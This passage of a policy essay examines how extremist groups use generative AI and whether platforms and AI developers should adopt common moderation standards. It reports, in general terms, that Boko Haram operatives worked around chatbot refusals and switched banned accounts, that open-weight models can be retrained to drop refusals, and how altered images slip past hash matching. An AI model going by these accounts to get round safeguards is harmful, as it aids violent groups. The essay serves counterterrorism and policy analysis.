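Cloned voices could let a leader address followers in languages he doesn't speak. Baele gives the example of Eric Adams, who as mayor of New York used AI to call residents in languages such as Mandarin and Yiddish. This shows that the technique works, but not that a terrorist group has used it this way. ADF Magazine lists voice cloning among the tools available to terrorists, but only in general terms. There is better evidence for other kinds of synthetic audio. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) quotes research by MEMRI, a media-monitoring organisation, which found terrorist groups exploring audio versions of their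 existing texts. Such recordings need a convincing voice, though not necessarily that of a well-known person.

### Recruitment and private use of chatbots

RSIS finds no evidence so far of organised use of chatbots for radicalisation. Recruitment by humans is slow. Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, for example, a Malaysian who joined the Islamic State in Syria, built trust with sympathisers through informal conversations on Facebook and Telegram. RSIS warns that AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks using other software, might in future build trust with many people at once by finding vulnerable users and approaching them under false identities.

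Experiments and hobby projects show that parts of it are possible. According to Baele, 4chan users adapted Meta's Llama model into an antisemitic chatbot. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on three years of posts from a 4chan board and had it post tens of thousands more there, and human users took a long time to work out what was happening. But these users had already chosen to spend time on an extremist board, and fooling them is much easier than winning over a stranger.

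In most known cases linking chatbots to radicalisation, no recruiter was behind the chatbot. Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had exchanged about 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot. In 2024, Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State after long conversations with chatbots. RSIS judges that in these cases the chatbots reinforced beliefs the users already held.

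Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, argues that existing counterterrorism monitoring can't detect such conversations. He has developed a product that monitors people's exchanges with AI, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. His account also shows that a developer can see conversations the police can't. OpenAI's systems reportedly flagged an account for planning gun violence in June 2025, and the company closed it without alerting the police. The user opened another account, and in February 2026 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

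Private use of AI by an organised group is a bigger problem for an account centred on posts. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy studied Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria, for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (2026). According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she did 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They said both of the group's main factions used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and review operations afterwards.

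The interviewees described an organised system in which foreign jihadists trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. One session included some 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Specialist units managed accounts and paid subscriptions, questioned the chatbots and passed advice up the chain of command. Most ordinary fighters had no direct access to the chatbots. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users tried to work around the refusal or asked outside trainers for help. They switched accounts if a company blocked one.

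This testimony comes from former members of the group, and any lower-ranking interviewees may have been describing tools that only others used. Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates her interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. Her study does not establish whether the same methods would defeat the latest safeguards. Those safeguards still seem far from complete. In tests by Tech Against Terrorism, cited by ASIS, an association of security professionals, AI models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases.

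A question to a chatbot about a weapon never appears on Facebook or Telegram, so neither platform's rules can stop it. The remaining checks are the AI company's refusals and account bans. Changing accounts after a ban is familiar from social media. The interviewees also used several companies' chatbots, but this doesn't show that they picked the most lenient ones, as Mitts's argument might lead one to expect. Former fighters said they also used AI for propaganda, according to *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026). Social media companies can moderate that material once somebody posts it, even though they never see the conversation that produced it.

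## Common standards for platforms and AI developers

Mitts's main remedy for uneven moderation is convergence, in which platforms adopt similar rules and enforce them similarly. The more companies ban a group, the less it gains by moving to another platform. Mitts told Wang that perfect convergence isn't realistic, but that platforms could coordinate more and share resources.

### The case for convergence

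In her *TIME* essay of 6 March 2025, Mitts limits the proposal to content that almost everyone considers harmful, mainly terrorist propaganda and calls for violence. She wants platforms to agree on "specific enforcement protocols" for this material as well as on general principles. If two companies ban the same video, but one deletes it within an hour and closes the account while the other waits for complaints and deletes only the video, an extremist group has good reason to prefer the second company.

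Five days later, Mitts (2025) made the case more broadly in *Content moderation is a policy problem, not just a platform problem*, an essay for her book's publisher. She wants people to treat moderation as a shared problem "more akin to environmental protection or public health" than to one company's community guidelines. In both fields, a town's strict rules do limited good if the pollution or infection comes from neighboring towns.

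Mitts's evidence comes from analyses of 60 platforms, which she writes show that violent groups find fewer safe havens where policies have really converged. Drawing on the book, Olaizola Rosenblat adds that when several platforms align on stricter rules, extremist organisations find it harder to keep official accounts and are more likely to be banned, but they also start spreading their material through unofficial accounts.

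The book's data cover 67 platforms rather than 60. Mitts doesn't explain the smaller figure in the essay, and according to Olaizola Rosenblat she doesn't list the 67 in the book. The 60 may be the platforms whose rules she could compare, but that is a guess. Including more platforms also wouldn't rule out other explanations for the finding. Platforms that align their rules may be the ones under the most public pressure or with the most moderators, and either could hinder extremists without any alignment.

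The move to unofficial accounts hurts a group because newcomers can no longer easily tell which accounts represent it, but it also makes moderation harder. Saltman and Gilmour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief from GIFCT and a German political foundation, note that anything a known terrorist network produces breaks the policies of GIFCT's members, even if it isn't violent. Under such a rule, a platform can remove a harmless-looking poster shared by an official account, but when an unknown supporter posts something similar, a moderator first has to connect it with the group.

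Convergence also helps only if platforms settle on strict rules. In the earlier three-platform example, suppose the group posts on all three platforms and each has a separate audience. Its scores of 10, 16 and 1 add up to 27. If every platform accepts only 10% of its posts, as A does, the total falls to about 12. If every platform accepts 80%, as B does, the total rises to about 97, because the largest audience sees most of what the group posts. Mitts is asking for strict shared rules, but X and Meta, which she criticises for loosening their rules, could converge on lenient ones.

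Generative AI makes strict convergence less effective but doesn't eliminate its effect. Suppose the group can soften its posts so that a strict platform accepts another 20% of them, each worth half as much as an original. Before the platforms align, softening posts for A brings the group's total to 37. Afterwards, it can use the same softened posts on all three platforms, for a total of about 24. Alignment then reduces the group's total by about a third, compared with more than half when it can't soften posts. The group also has less work to do, since one version now fits every platform.

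### Shared tools and the limits of hash matching

A small platform can quickly copy a large one's rules, but it needs software and staff to enforce them. Mitts recommends ROOST, which offers open-source software and shared databases for finding material known to incite violence. Foundations and technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Roblox, fund it. Mitts has a tie to the project, as she is a member of Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, which incubated it.

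She also points to GIFCT's hash database. Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter announced GIFCT in June 2017, and by the end of 2025 it had more than 35 member companies. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) report that in early 2024 the database held over 2.3 million hashes covering 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts.

A simple image hash shows why such a database is good at finding copies. A program shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each of the others, which gives a string of 64 digits. When someone uploads a picture, the program hashes it the same way and counts how many digits differ from each string in the database. If it treats 10 or fewer differences as a match, it would catch both a compressed copy of a banned picture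 that differs in 3 digits and a slightly cropped one that differs in 8.

If somebody alters the picture heavily, the new string might differ in 20 digits, and the program would miss it. A newly generated picture has no original in the database to match, and its string will typically differ from an unrelated picture's in about 32 digits, half the total. Raising the limit to 20 would catch the altered picture but also flag more innocent pictures that resemble a banned one. Real systems are more elaborate but face the same trade-off.

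Extremists already exploit this weakness. Saltman and Gilmour describe footage of the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which someone had covered the victims with cartoon "minions" to evade detection and make the killings look like a game. They add that GIFCT's members were seeing altered and synthetic material designed to get past moderation before generative AI came into wide use. AI makes such alterations easier.

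Once a moderator identifies the minions version and adds its hash, the software can catch copies of it too. Hash matching therefore works well when thousands of people share one AI-generated song, because moderators have to find it only once, but it works badly when a thousand different songs each appear once.

Adam Hadley, the head of Tech Against Terrorism, warned of the second case in 2023. He told The Jerusalem Post that if terrorists used generative AI to manipulate images at scale, it "could well destroy hash-sharing as a solution". Later reports describe more use of AI but no collapse of hash-sharing. Blasiak (2025), in *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, cites growing evidence that extremists use AI to disguise content from detection, but still considers most of their uses of AI exploratory. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, finds that extremists are increasingly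 adopting AI for translation and propaganda, but that cybercriminals still cause the most sophisticated and scalable harms.

Hadley's fear seems closer to coming true in child protection. Kelley and colleagues warn that offenders can generate endless new abuse images, while the hash system was designed for a few hundred thousand that circulated repeatedly. Propaganda is different because a group usually wants many people to share the same recognisable video, and a file's hash becomes more useful as the file spreads.

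Classifiers can assess material without matching it to a known original. Saltman and Gilmour list software that recognises a group's logo, sorts text by its language and context, or estimates whether two accounts belong to the same person. Linking accounts in this way could identify a banned propagandist who returns with entirely new AI-made material.

But propagandists can leave out the logo. An expert on violent extremism told Kelley and colleagues about AI-generated landscapes that reproduce fragments of terrorist propaganda. Followers recognise the pattern, but the platforms' moderation misses it. Platforms could use generative AI to produce training examples of such images, or to decide clear cases and leave ambiguous ones to human moderators. However, the experts doubted that software could yet be trusted to interpret coded language and local context.

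Sharing classifiers would also spread their mistakes, and Mitts has warned of the backlash when platforms wrongly remove posts. Kelley and colleagues suggest sharing test sets as well, such as a common collection of labelled hate speech. Each platform could then keep software suited to its own service and still find out how much that software misses.

### Could AI developers converge too?

In the *TIME* essay, Mitts proposes convergence among platforms. She does not extend the proposal there to the companies that build AI models, and she mentions OpenAI only as a funder of ROOST.

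The argument for extending common standards to AI developers is that someone refused by one chatbot can try another. GIFCT (2025), a report by GIFCT's AI working group that doesn't necessarily represent GIFCT's views, uses the term "safe havens" for countries with permissive AI rules. According to the report, extremists target the most permissive or least prepared environments, and small AI startups are particularly vulnerable. The report doesn't support the claim about targeting with an example of a group choosing a model in this way.

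The study by Kelley and colleagues contains a little evidence of such movement. They held five workshops between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams and violent extremism. One expert on hate and harassment said attackers had experimented with commercial chatbots and were moving to open-source models as the chatbots' safeguards improved. This shift resembles the migration Mitts describes among platforms, but it is one person's observation, and the workshops predate the latest models.

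A developer that hosts its own model can check every request before the model answers. Saltman and Gilmour describe filters that neutralise violent language in a request, and safeguards that take earlier requests into account, so that a user can't get a recipe for explosives by splitting the request into innocent-looking questions. The developer can also suspend a user's account. A determined user can still open another one, but these measures give the developer repeated chances to intervene.

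The developer loses those chances with an open-weight model, which users run on their own computers. Even if the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, users can retrain their copy until it complies. The GIFCT working group mentions preventing such changes and building safeguards into hardware, but says hardware safeguards are typically untested at scale.

A downloaded model is therefore a more durable haven than a small platform. TamTam could remove the Terrorgram channels after hosting them, but a developer can't recall copies of a model it has released. Even if every major AI company adopted the same strict rules, a group would need only one capable model without safeguards and the knowledge to run it. The group would still have to post its propaganda on a platform to reach an audience, and common rules apply there however the propaganda was made. Using a model to plan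 an attack doesn't require posting anything.

Most current proposals would have developers share knowledge rather than adopt identical rules. Saltman and Gilmour suggest a common classification of how different extremists use AI, which a small developer could adopt without paying for its own research. The working group wants GIFCT to build a portal where member companies can follow trends, share warning signs and test models against the same scenarios.

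Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, go further and call for regular channels between AI companies and social media platforms. They see promise in a signal-sharing community that GIFCT set up in early 2026 and in the Frontier Model Forum, where leading AI developers exchange safety practices. They would also include outside researchers, who can report on niche sites that are unlikely to join any formal scheme.

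Such a channel could help with the main weakness of hash matching. If a developer caught a user generating recruitment posters, it could send the posters' hashes to platforms before anyone uploaded them. The user could still alter the posters, and the channel wouldn't cover anything made with an open-weight model. The developer would also have to keep and share material from private sessions, and the GIFCT working group already lists privacy among the constraints on monitoring.

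Czerwinsky and Macdonald's findings also make a common rule harder to justify. Their recommendations draw on a report that compares jihadist, far-right, violent misogynist and nihilistic users of AI. Researchers produced the report in partnership with the Christchurch Call Foundation, according to VOX-Pol's *Upcoming Webinar* (2026). Czerwinsky and Macdonald argue that generic safeguards miss differences in these groups' language and symbols, and that AI-generated extremist content falls below moderation thresholds, many of which focus on obvious names, slogans and explicit incitement.

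Mitts limits common standards to explicit material because people broadly agree about it, but softened AI propaganda often falls outside that category. If platforms and developers widened the standards to include it, they would lose much of the agreement that makes a common rule possible. I expect shared tests to be easier to agree on than shared rules for borderline content.

 Developers can run the same test and still set different limits.

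Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, reports that the Christchurch Call Foundation used its Elevate benchmark to examine how 11 chatbots handle conversations that carry a risk of radicalisation. A common test lets outsiders compare developers, but a public ranking could also show extremists which chatbot is most lenient.

After a company detects a dangerous user, it still has to decide what to do. Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that OpenAI went against its own safety team's recommendations by staying silent before the Tumbler Ridge attack. A common standard for developers would need to cover when to report a threat as well as when to refuse a request.

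Stricter refusals also hinder some legitimate work. Kelley and colleagues point out that a model designed to avoid every topic involving children refuses to help child-safety experts, who may then resort to less secure open-weight models. They suggest giving vetted experts special access to hosted models.

### Who would control the standards?

Mitts herself warns, in a passage of the book that Stabile quotes, that convergence can "give too much power over online speech to a small number of ...". If a company wrongly adds a news report about a massacre to a shared database, dozens of platforms could remove it, and the journalist would have nowhere obvious to appeal. If platforms decided separately, the report might survive on some of them.

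In the *TIME* essay, Mitts proposes keeping the shared category narrow. That reduces disputes, but somebody still has to decide what belongs in the category. Stabile wants more transparency about what shared databases contain. GIFCT's *2023 Annual Transparency Report* (2025) covers feedback on hashes and requests from law enforcement, which is a start, but a report can't replace an appeals process.

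Governments can also widen a narrow category without any change to the platforms' rules, because platforms rely heavily on government lists of terrorist organisations when they define terrorist content. In February 2025 the United States added several cartels to its list, and Canada later designated many of the same groups. Stabile adds that senior US officials had threatened to use counterterrorism tools against civil rights activists, and asks how GIFCT would respond to pressure to change its priorities. Olaizola Rosenblat raises the same concern about anti-democratic governments, and notes that Mitts acknowledges the risk of "censorship creep" in the book.

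A rule against explicit calls for violence is less open to government influence than a rule against listed groups, because moderators can judge the words without consulting a government's list. But it would let through the milder material that listed groups use to recruit. Extending a list-based standard to AI developers would increase the risk, because a government that influenced the list could then affect what people ask a chatbot in private as well as what they publish.

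Convergence also depends on commitments that companies can withdraw. Stabile reports that several of GIFCT's founders have cut their safety teams, and that X reportedly left GIFCT's board in late 2024, although it still took part in the 2025 working groups. If large platforms contribute fewer hashes, the database becomes less useful to everyone. Only YouTube reports how many it contributes, so outsiders can't easily tell whether contributions are falling.

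The Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies made after the mosque attacks, had a similar weakness. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) noted that signatories had virtually no reporting requirements, so a company could take credit for joining while cutting its moderation.

Free tools such as ROOST's address part of this objection by helping platforms that want to remove terrorist propaganda but can't afford the software. They don't help with platforms that attract users by promising not to moderate them. Voluntary cooperation can still be worthwhile without full participation, and Stabile defends GIFCT on these grounds. He thinks Mitts's focus on text may lead her to understate the value of its emergency procedures, which help companies limit the spread of livestreamed attacks and attackers' manifestos.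 Slowing the spread of this material for a few hours matters even if some sites refuse to help.

Olaizola Rosenblat also asks whether uniform rules would deepen resentment among people who already distrust institutions. Mitts's work on suspended users makes this a reasonable concern. Uniform rules would leave extremists fewer places to recruit such people, but might also make their claims of censorship more convincing. Mitts's other recommendation in the book is to make moderation more legitimate in users' eyes, which Olaizola Rosenblat calls aspirational at best because people disagree about what counts as extremism.

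The reviewer's broader complaint is that the book spends only two paragraphs on remedies. Mitts's two essays, published five months before the review, fill in part of what the reviewer found missing. In *TIME*, Mitts names the kinds of content she would start with, asks for common enforcement as well as common rules, and identifies organisations that could help. That is enough for a platform to act on, but she doesn't say who should settle disputed cases or what should happen to a platform that refuses to take part.

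The Princeton essay's comparison with public health and environmental protection suggests a larger role for governments, which can compel companies to take part, while GIFCT can only invite them. Requiring participation could bring in the platforms that ROOST can't persuade, but it would also increase government influence over online speech, which is what makes shared standards risky.
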